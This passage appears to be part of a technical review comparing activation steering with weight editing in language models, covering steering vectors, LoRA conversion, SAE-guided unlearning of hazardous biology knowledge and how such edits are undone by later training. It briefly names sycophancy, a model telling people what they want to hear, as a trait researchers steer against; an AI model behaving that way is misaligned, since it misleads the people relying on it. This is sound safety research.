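In one dimension, suppose the score is −(x − 3)², so that activations near 3 express the concept best. With α = 0.25, the edit maps x to 0.5x + 1.5, which moves every activation halfway to 3. An activation of 0 rises to 1.5 and one of 5 falls to 4, whereas adding a constant vector would move both in the same direction.

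Zhu and Khalili tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They edited the output of one attention head in Llama 2 7B, where the change can be written into a linear layer. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, and the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Edit | Truthful × informative |
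|---|---|
| Quadratic probe, adapting to each input | 20.43% |
| Quadratic probe, fixed at its average direction | 13.47% |
| Linear probe | 13.28% |
| Difference in means | 18.82% |

They conclude that the gain comes from adapting to the input. The comparison with the fixed version supports this, but that version was a poor constant vector. The quadratic edit's advantage over the difference in means, which is also constant, is only 1.6 percentage points. The quadratic edit also raised the model's loss on ordinary text to 2.41, compared with 2.17 for the difference in means. On Gemma 3 12B, its advantage was larger (20.68% against 16.36%) and its loss was slightly lower than that of the difference in means.

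### What a weight edit does to activations

One can also start from a weight edit and look for an equivalent activation edit. Changing W to W + ΔW shifts the layer's output on input x by ΔW x, which depends on the input. The simplest such change is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which adds the vector u to the output, scaled by v·x.

With u = (0, 3) and v = (1, 0), the input (1, 0) moves by (0, 3) and the input (0, 1) does not move at all. If the two are equally common, the constant vector with the smallest squared error is their average, (0, 1.5). It is wrong by 1.5 on each. In general, the average squared error of the best constant vector is

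‖u‖² Var(v·x)

which here is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, or 1.5².

Suppose v·x is large for letters to public officials and near zero for text messages, and u adds formal tone. The weight edit makes the letters formal and leaves the text messages alone, while the best constant vector makes both somewhat formal. If v·x were about the same on all texts, the constant vector would have nearly the same effect as the weight edit. The fine-tuning method LoRA adds a few rank-one terms of this kind to each matrix it changes, so how well a constant vector can replace each term also depends on how much its v·x varies across texts.

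Unlike a latent, a rank-one edit has no threshold, so it also responds to inputs that point away from v. For example, it moves the input (−1, 0) by (0, −3).

### When small changes are equivalent

Real fine-tuning changes many matrices with nonlinear functions between them. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare fine-tuning with steering by keeping only the first-order terms, which are proportional to the change, and dropping products of changes. For example, suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights of 1. If each weight rises by 0.1, the result is 1.21 and the first-order estimate is 1.2. If each rises by 1, the result is 4 and the estimate is 3. The approximation is good for small edits and poor for large ones, which Adila and colleagues name as a limit of their theory.

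They apply it to the type of MLP block that Llama, Gemma and Qwen use. It multiplies two sets of numbers coordinate by coordinate, which the symbol ⊙ denotes:

W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here h is the block's input and φ a nonlinear function with derivative φ′. Shifting h by a small Δh changes the output by about

W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ W_g Δh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u Δh]

Changing the weights gives the same expression with (ΔW_g)h in place of W_g Δh and (ΔW_u)h in place of W_u Δh, plus the extra term (ΔW_d)m. Adila and colleagues conclude that the two changes differ only by this term, which an edit to the block's output can supply but an edit to its input cannot. However, the other terms usually differ too, because a single shift Δh would have to reproduce the effects of both ΔW_g and ΔW_u, and these blocks have more neurons than the stream has dimensions. This further strengthens the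 case for editing the output.

They then edit the residual stream after the whole layer. In a Llama model, the MLP block's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the layer's full output, so an edit to the MLP block alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes. Their edit adds W₂W₁h at every layer, where h is now the activation after the layer and W₁ and W₂ are small trained matrices. Across six tasks, its average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence, since even after full fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B scored only 51.4% on Winogrande, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%.

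Adila and colleagues also trained a version with a single vector per layer, which a model with biases could store exactly. It fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, depending on the model. On ListOps, a task with long inputs, Qwen 3 4B lost 11.8 points with single vectors and 3.1 with the matrices. Constant vectors can do much, but not all, of what fine-tuning does on these tasks. The version with matrices works better but is harder to store in the weights because it acts on the residual stream.

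Weight edits and activation edits can also produce different functions. Suppose a layer computes x + ReLU(x), which maps 1 to 2 and −1 to −1. We want to keep the first output and change the second to −0.5.

- Changing the weight on the ReLU has no effect on the input −1, because the ReLU is zero there.
- Multiplying the layer's output by 0.5 corrects the −1 but also turns the 2 into 1.
- Doing both works. With a weight of 3 on the ReLU, the outputs are 4 and −1, and halving them gives 2 and −0.5.

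Adila and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of edit together. At first the two edits learned nearly the same thing, so the researchers constrained them to write in orthogonal directions. The combination was best or tied for best in five of nine comparisons with full fine-tuning, LoRA and steering alone. The extra flexibility helps in some cases, but we can't tell which from the theory alone.

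### From fine-tuning to steering vectors

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) turn LoRA edits into constant vectors. They scale the edit by a strength s and measure how fast an activation changes as s rises from zero. This rate varies with the input, so they average it over many prompts. For a single matrix, the rate is ΔW x, and its average in the rank-one example above is again (0, 1.5).

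The conversion can introduce error in two ways, because the activation may not change in proportion to s and the rate of change may differ from prompt to prompt. Kunda and colleagues give bounds on both errors. They also developed HeRD-Merging, a method for combining several LoRA edits that is designed to keep both errors small.

They tested three styles: heavy analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. For each style, they trained LoRA on about 10,000 conversations that GPT-5.5 had rewritten. They then steered three models at a single layer toward one, two or all three styles at once, and used classifiers to check the replies for each style. The table gives averages over the three models.

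| Style | Best other steering method | First-Order Steering with HeRD-Merging | LoRA edits merged into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 2.6% | 19.8% | 74.8% |
| Bullet points | 45.8% | 65.9% | 94.4% |
| Sophisticated language | 44.1% | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| Average | 30.3% | 46.4% | 79.9% |

The vectors did better than the other steering methods but much worse than the weights they came from. That gap reflects more than what the conversion loses, because the merged weights acted in every layer and the vectors in only one. The gap is widest for analogies, perhaps because an analogy has to fit the question, while bullet points look much the same in any reply. The vectors' advantage over the other steering methods also varied, and was only 0.7 percentage points on Gemma 4 E2B (32.0% against 31.3%).

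The method requires a fine-tuned version of the model to produce a vector, so it is of little use to someone who wants to avoid fine-tuning. It could help someone who already has LoRA edits and wants to turn the behaviour up or down while the model runs.

### From prompts to weights

An instruction in a prompt also changes activations without changing weights, and Mazzawi and colleagues try to store its effect. Let a be the output of an attention step for one token when the instruction is absent, and a + δ the output when it is present. If W is the matrix that reads this output, one can add the rank-one patch

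Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

The patched matrix maps a to Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), which is exactly what the original matrix gives with the instruction. A second patch adds δ to the block's output to make up for the part of the instruction's effect that travels along the residual stream.

These patches are exact but differ for every token, so they are no more permanent than the prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues replace them with one vector and one matrix per layer, chosen to fit the patches of many tokens with the least squared error. The best vector is the mean of the δs, which gives a reason for the common practice of steering with differences between average activations. The best matrix is a combination of rank-one terms, and unlike the vector, it can have different effects on different inputs.

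They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B. With patches made from ten examples, the model added or multiplied three single-digit numbers without an instruction and got every answer right, but the test had only 20 new examples and the reported figure is the best result over ten training steps. When translating single French words into English, the patched model scored 92.7% without an instruction, and the original model scored 97.4% with one. The patched model did worse at naming capitals, scoring 47.6% against 79.0% for the original model with an instruction. This was despite the original model already being able to name capitals, so that the patch only had to replace the instruction.

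Storing new information was harder still. Mazzawi and colleagues gave the model a made-up dictionary and then asked for its entries. With the dictionary in the prompt, the original model always answered correctly. The patched model did well as long as the questions used the same wordings as those from which the patch was made:

| Entries in the dictionary | Same wordings | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
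| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

Much of what the larger patches stored was therefore a response to particular sentences. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and think better regularisation, which penalises large changes to the weights, may reduce it.

### Using a steering vector to choose a weight edit

A steering edit copied exactly into the weights has the same side effects as the original, because it produces the same activations. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead use the steering vector to design a different edit. They argue that steering disturbs the whole activation although only some attention heads and neurons produce a given behaviour, so they look for those components and edit them one at a time.

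For each component with output matrix W, they measure the cosine g between the steering direction d and the component's average output. A component that usually writes along d has a positive g, and one that writes against it has a negative g. The edit is

λ d kᵀ, where k is Wᵀd scaled to length one

Since kᵀ is proportional to dᵀW, this is the formula for strengthening or weakening a direction, a·ddᵀW, with a separate strength λ for each component. λ is zero when g is within a threshold of zero, and grows with g beyond it. With a threshold of 0.2 and a scale of 0.3, for example, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.3 = 1, one with g = 0.1 gets no edit, and one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5, which weakens its opposition to d.

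Sun and colleagues compared this with three steering methods on two models for each of three goals: refusing disguised harmful requests, preferring truthful answers, and reasoning in fewer tokens. They report that it beat the best steering method by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2%, respectively, at the same accuracy on unrelated tasks. On Mistral 7B, however, one ordinary steering method matched it at refusing harmful requests. For each goal, they tried several settings and reported the ones that did best on separate validation data.

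The edits for refusal and truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. This may explain why the two methods that steer at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning. Sun and colleagues computed their steering vectors from averages, but the method can use any direction in the space a component writes to. An SAE latent's decoder direction could therefore replace the steering vector, though they did not test this.

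## Does rewriting the weights remove what steering only suppresses?

If steering leaves knowledge in the network and only keeps it out of the output, a weight edit that exactly copies the steering does the same. Other weight edits might remove the knowledge, and research on unlearning tests whether they do. Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Retraining a language model without the material would achieve this but takes too much compute, so researchers edit the existing weights instead. They then measure how far the model's scores on the material fall and how much its other abilities suffer.

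### Unlearning with clamped latents

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used SAE latents to try to make two small Gemma models unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for this knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The unedited model therefore scores 100% on these questions, and a model without the knowledge should score about 25%.

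The researchers chose latents that fired often on texts about the subject and rarely on Wikipedia articles, and edited a latent only on tokens where it was active. Setting latents to zero was ineffective. In a case study, they clamped a latent for evolution and natural selection that reached a maximum of about 11 on the test material. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question on that topic with over 99% probability, and setting it to −5 changed little. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with over 99% probability.

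The failure at zero fits the earlier finding that other latents and the reconstruction error can carry part of a concept. The result at −20 doesn't look like forgetting either, since a model that had lost the knowledge should be unsure of the answer. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether an edit like this destroys information or replaces it with wrong information.

Clamping 10 to 20 latents at once made Gemma 2 2B fail a significant share of the questions. Farrell and colleagues compared this with RMU, which fine-tunes three layers of the model to push activations on the unwanted texts towards a random vector while keeping activations on ordinary text close to their original values. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping harmed answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, although it seemed to raise the prediction loss on web text by a smaller amount.

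They also checked whether the latents' directions mattered by clamping a random other latent whenever a chosen one fired. In Gemma 2 2B, this worked much less well than clamping the chosen latent. In the older Gemma 2B, it worked about as well, so the SAE may have mainly detected the subject in that model, after which any strong disturbance was enough.

Farrell and colleagues point out that the original knowledge is still in the weights, but they think the method may be useful when people can use a model only through its provider's service.

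### Clamping only in the relevant context

A latent for biology may also fire on a stray word in a history question, and clamping it there causes needless damage. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore decide whether to clamp based on the whole text. Their method, DSG, computes the share of tokens on which at least one of the chosen latents fires. If this share exceeds a threshold, DSG clamps all the chosen latents to a large negative value on every token; otherwise, it changes nothing. In the main experiment, they set the threshold so that only about 5% of ordinary texts exceeded it.

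Suppose the threshold is 30% of tokens. If a 20-token question on the unwanted subject activates the latents on 8 tokens, or 40%, DSG edits all 20, while the earlier method would have edited only those 8. If a history question of the same length activates a latent on one token, DSG edits nothing. The earlier method would have edited that token.

The table gives Gemma 2 2B's scores as a share of the questions that the original model always answered correctly. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues report the settings with the lowest biology score among those that kept at least 99% of the answers to unrelated questions.

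| Method | Biology questions still correct | Unrelated questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping token by token | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

DSG comes close to the 25% expected from guessing. Part of its advantage comes from a better choice of latents, which lowered the biology score by 8% on average even without the whole-text rule. The rule mostly protects answers to unrelated questions when the clamp is strong.

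In a harder test, the model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but remember a fan wiki about them. DSG cut the score for knowledge of the novels by 94.7%, and the score for the wiki rose slightly. RMU cut the score for the novels by only 3.9%. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted text, removed almost all knowledge of the novels but also destroyed 98% of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. DSG was less effective against memorised passages, cutting the score for reproducing them word for word by 44.7%.

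These results answer Farrell and colleagues' complaint about side effects, but DSG doesn't change the weights either.

### Training the model to stop using the latents

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use latents to guide fine-tuning, after which nobody needs the SAE to run the model. They process a collection of unwanted texts and a collection of harmless ones, and select the latents that fire on more tokens in the unwanted texts and are also much stronger there overall. They then train a LoRA edit to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

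- the average activity of the selected latents on the unwanted texts (plus a smaller term for the activity of all latents)
- the squared distance between the edited and the original model's activations on the harmless texts
- the same distance, in the last layer only, on a few harmless sentences about the unwanted subject.

The harmless texts come from the same field as the unwanted ones. For biology, the unwanted texts were expert abstracts on virology, and the harmless ones covered biology in general. On unwanted texts, RMU moves the entire activation, while CRISP mainly penalises the selected latents. The third term is meant to keep the model fluent on harmless questions about the subject.

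The next table gives results on the biology questions. The percentages are out of all test questions, including those the original model got wrong, so they aren't comparable with the DSG figures. Fluency ranges from 0 to 2.

| Model | Edit | Unwanted material | Harmless biology | Fluency on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 0.56 |
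| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 0.92 |

On Llama, CRISP did better than RMU on every measure. On Gemma, RMU lowered the unwanted score slightly more, but it also did more damage to performance on harmless biology. Neither method preserved the original fluency.

The cybersecurity tests are less informative because Gemma answered only 33.9% of the questions correctly before any edit, not far above chance, so there was little to remove. CRISP lowered this to 27.3%, but the unedited model did better than all the edited ones on the combined score that Ashuach and colleagues use to rank the methods (52.6 against 49.0 for CRISP).

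CRISP selects latents by their activity, so it can find ones that a search through descriptions would miss. One selected latent in Gemma was described as being about flowers, but it also fired on texts about viral replication. Another, described as being about financial crises, also fired on texts about poisoning. If such latents represent several concepts, suppressing them to remove one concept may affect the others.

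### Editing the vectors stored in MLP blocks

PISCES, the method that Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, propose, changes the weights without fine-tuning. It relies on the way an MLP block computes its output:

MLP(x) = Σ a_i v_i

Here a_i is the value of neuron i for the current input, and v_i is a stored vector that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to a_i. An SAE trained on MLP outputs has learned directions for sums of these vectors, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply it to the vectors themselves. In this way, a dictionary of activations becomes a tool for editing weights. The procedure has three steps:

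1. Find latents whose decoder directions point towards words for the concept, and remove unsuitable ones by hand.
2. Run every v_i through the SAE's encoder, and select the vectors on which one of these latents scores at least a set fraction of its highest score for any neuron.
3. In each selected vector, change the latent's score to a negative value, decode the result, and store it in place of v_i.

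Suppose a neuron's stored vector is 2g + w, where g is a direction for golf and w is one for weather. Changing the coefficient of g from 2 to −1 gives −g + w. When the neuron's value is 3, it used to add 6g + 3w to the residual stream and now adds −3g + 3w. When its value is 0, the edit has no effect. The edit's effect therefore depends on the input, as a clamp's does, but the edit needs no extra block because it uses a nonlinearity the model already has.

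Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, with 50 open questions on each. After the PISCES edit, Gemma 2 2B kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on the concept, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 7.7%. After RMU, they kept 21.8% and 8.3%, though the difference on Llama is well within the margin of error. PISCES's clearest advantage was in preserving accuracy on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after the removal of Harry Potter. Gemma kept 84.1% of its accuracy on similar topics, compared with 77.2% after RMU and 53.9% after ELM, a method that trains a LoRA edit on the model's output probabilities.

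### Restricting where the weights can move

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the basic procedure of RMU and uses an SAE to constrain it. The decoder directions of the latents most closely associated with the unwanted subject span a "relevant" subspace of activation space, and those of the latents least active on that subject span an "irrelevant" one.

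Wang and colleagues first project RMU's random vector onto the irrelevant subspace, so that the activations move towards directions with no known link to the subject. They also add a penalty on changes to the weights:

λ Σ ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

Here p₀ and p are a set of weights before and after the change, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the relevant subspace. If this subspace is the line along (1, 0, 0) and training changes the weights by (0.3, 0.4, 0), the penalty applies only to the 0.4 and equals 0.16λ. Training can therefore change how the weights handle the subject's directions without penalty, but any other change is penalized.

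The irrelevant subspace may be less well chosen than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues' procedure makes directions orthogonal only within each set, although they describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to all the relevant directions. Dead latents can also end up in the irrelevant set, because a latent that never fires gets the lowest possible relevance score.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by 3.22% more than RMU did. On disguised versions of the questions, accuracy was 13.59% lower than with clamped latents and 2.83% lower than with RMU. RMU, which uses no SAE, therefore already achieves most of the improvement over clamping.

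### The dictionary still needs suitable latents

All three of these methods change the weights permanently, but they use a dictionary to decide what to change. In the PISCES experiments on Gemma, erasure worked best for concepts with closely matching latents. Across the eleven concepts, the better the latents matched, the less accuracy tended to remain after erasure (correlation −0.72). Results were worse for uranium, which lacked the clear latents that golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland had. The model also tended to score lower on MMLU when the researchers had edited many latents for a concept.

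If an SAE has only a broad latent for London, someone using it to erase the concept "London borough" must either damage the model's knowledge of London as a whole or leave its knowledge of the boroughs intact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues both list this dependence on the SAE's latents as a limitation. RMU needs only example texts, so it works without a matching latent, though it tends to do more harm to related knowledge.

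### What later training brings back

A stored edit survives copying, but people also train the models they download. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested what remains of an edit after further training on texts about the erased concept, with the answers to the test questions removed. If the edit had erased the knowledge, this training should not bring those answers back. The table gives accuracy as a share of the original model's for four of the methods they tested. MEMIT overwrites many individual facts.

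| Method | Gemma 2 2B, after the edit | Gemma 2 2B, after further training | Llama 3.1 8B, after the edit | Llama 3.1 8B, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1% | 52.1% | 24.5% | 100.8% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 85.4% | 21.2% | 103.1% |
| RMU | 21.8% | 79.4% | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| PISCES | 14.3% | 51.5% | 7.7% | 65.4% |

On Llama, the first three methods hid the knowledge almost completely without removing it. PISCES did better, but the model still recovered more than half of its original accuracy. MEMIT matched PISCES on Gemma, but it also cut the model's MMLU score to 57% of the original, so general damage may explain part of its result.

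The test may overstate how much knowledge survived, because a model can work out some answers from related texts even if it never knew them. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned the concept would show how large this effect is. But this effect can't explain the whole recovery, because it would raise the scores for all methods, and PISCES ended up about 28 percentage points below RMU on both models.

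Behaviour can also return after ordinary training that isn't meant to test the edit. In August 2026, Glass and colleagues published results for the brevity edit from the previous section. After the edit, replies from the five models averaged 60.7 tokens. They then trained all the weights of the edited models in two common ways. After one of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that a second model rates highly, the average was still 59.4 tokens. Models given the same training without the edit averaged 95.9 tokens, so the edit was still responsible for most of the brevity.

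After supervised fine-tuning on general questions and answers, the average was 68.6 tokens, but the models differed widely. Three Llama models kept the whole effect, while SOLAR 10.7B went from 72.1 tokens back to 128.2, slightly above its original 126.5. An edit that suppressed an existing behaviour was less durable, losing 69% of its effect on average even though only about 0.1% of the training examples showed that behaviour.

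To test whether training had simply reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues compared the weight changes from each. Across all 20 runs, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even in models that had fully returned to their old behaviour.

This can happen even in a model with two weights, both 1, whose output is their sum. An edit sets the first weight to 0, so the output drops from 2 to 1. Later training raises the second weight to 2, and the output is 2 again, although the first weight is still 0. Glass and colleagues don't know which other parts of the language models took over. Finding an edit still present in the weights is therefore weak evidence that it still works, and they recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

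Their edits used directions computed from contrasting prompts, so the results may not carry over exactly to CRISP or PISCES. Clamps can also lose their effect. When Muhamed and colleagues trained a model further on the forgotten subject and then applied DSG, its accuracy rose gradually. RMU alone lost its effect much faster. With both methods, accuracy stayed near chance throughout the test, so an operator who controls the model may get the most protection by combining a weight edit with a clamp.

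### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Methods such as ROME rewrite a single fact. ROME's developers first used causal tracing to find where a model holds the fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J predicted "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then copied activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, to see where this restored the answer.

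ROME edits the last matrix of the MLP block in a layer chosen from the average tracing results. It adds a rank-one term uvᵀ, where u changes the output towards the new answer and v determines how much of the change each input receives. Suppose the block's neurons have the values (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another landmark. With v = (1, 0), the other landmark would receive 60% of the change, but with v = (1, −0.75) it receives none and the Space Needle still receives all of it. ROME uses statistics about many other subjects to find a suitable v.

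Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one in several layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that people usually edit. Yet in layer 6, the default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a strong tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

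These percentages need careful interpretation, because there was little variation for tracing to explain. Edits achieved over 96% of the possible gain in nearly every layer and did much worse only in the last one. But the high success rate supports the same conclusion, because if an edit works almost anywhere, finding where a fact is stored can't be necessary for changing it.

A likely reason is that a block that doesn't hold a fact can still add a vector to the residual stream that outweighs the fact. The original fact may then remain elsewhere in the weights. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them and got the same result. Only one of their four task variants showed a relationship. That variant was designed to resemble tracing closely, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

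Likewise, a clear SAE latent in layer 13 shows that the concept is present there, but not that layer 13 is the best place to remove it. Wang and colleagues chose their layer by trying six, and clamping latents in layer 3 lowered the unwanted score most.

### Steering with weights or with activations

Another way to change a model's behaviour is to move its weights in a computed direction. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced task vectors, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. Adding a task vector to a model's weights improves its performance on that task, and researchers can also subtract a vector or combine several.

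*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* extends this to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, both on a small and narrow set of examples. With θ for the original weights and θ₊ and θ₋ for those of the two copies, the edited weights are

θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

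where k sets the direction and strength. If the two copies changed a pair of weights by (3, 1) and (−1, 1), the difference is (4, 0). The change they share, perhaps due to the format of the examples, cancels out.

According to the paper, this often generalises further than activation steering, so the effect carries over to situations unlike the training examples. The paper also says that it's unclear how far this goes, and that the method may miss subtle bad behaviour that people can't detect. Preliminary evidence suggests the weight direction may also help with diagnosis. If unrelated fine-tuning moves the weights in a similar direction, this could reveal an unwanted trait before anyone finds an input that triggers it.

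Other comparisons don't consistently favor either weight edits or activation edits. The LoRA edits of Kunda and colleagues did better than the steering vectors derived from them, but the LoRA edits also acted in more layers. In the WMDP tests, DSG lowered the unwanted score further than RMU did. Some of these differences probably depend less on whether an edit changes weights or activations than on how well it separates relevant from irrelevant inputs.

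### Which edit for which purpose

An activation edit is better for diagnosis. A researcher can change one latent, compare the output with and without the change, and know that nothing else in the model is different. Fine-tuning can change many things at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused an effect.

Editing activations also works best for temporary control, provided the operator keeps the weights and the code. The DSG results suggest making such control conditional on the whole text. Ostermann and colleagues find mixed evidence on how well several steering edits combine.

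Anyone who releases a model's weights needs a weight edit, since recipients can run the model without a clamp. CRISP and PISCES are reasonable candidates if the SAE has good latents for the material, and RMU is if it doesn't. None of them guarantees removal, so the developer should test the edited model after further training. If the knowledge must be absent, leaving the material out of the original training data is safer than relying on any of these methods.

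Methods such as MEMIT are well suited to correcting many individual facts, but poorly suited to editing whole concepts, because someone would have to list every fact that involves each concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that erasing ten concepts with PISCES takes about as much computation as erasing one, because the computationally heavy search through the latents happens only once. RMU takes ten times as much for ten concepts as for one. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to train the SAE, and it doesn't measure the combined damage from ten edits.

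Repeated unlearning is a particular problem for fine-tuning. When Muhamed and colleagues made four unlearning requests in a row, fine-tuned models got worse with each one, while DSG remained stable because it only had to update its list of latents. A provider might receive far more than four requests in a year, though, and a longer list of latents makes ordinary text more likely to trigger the clamp.
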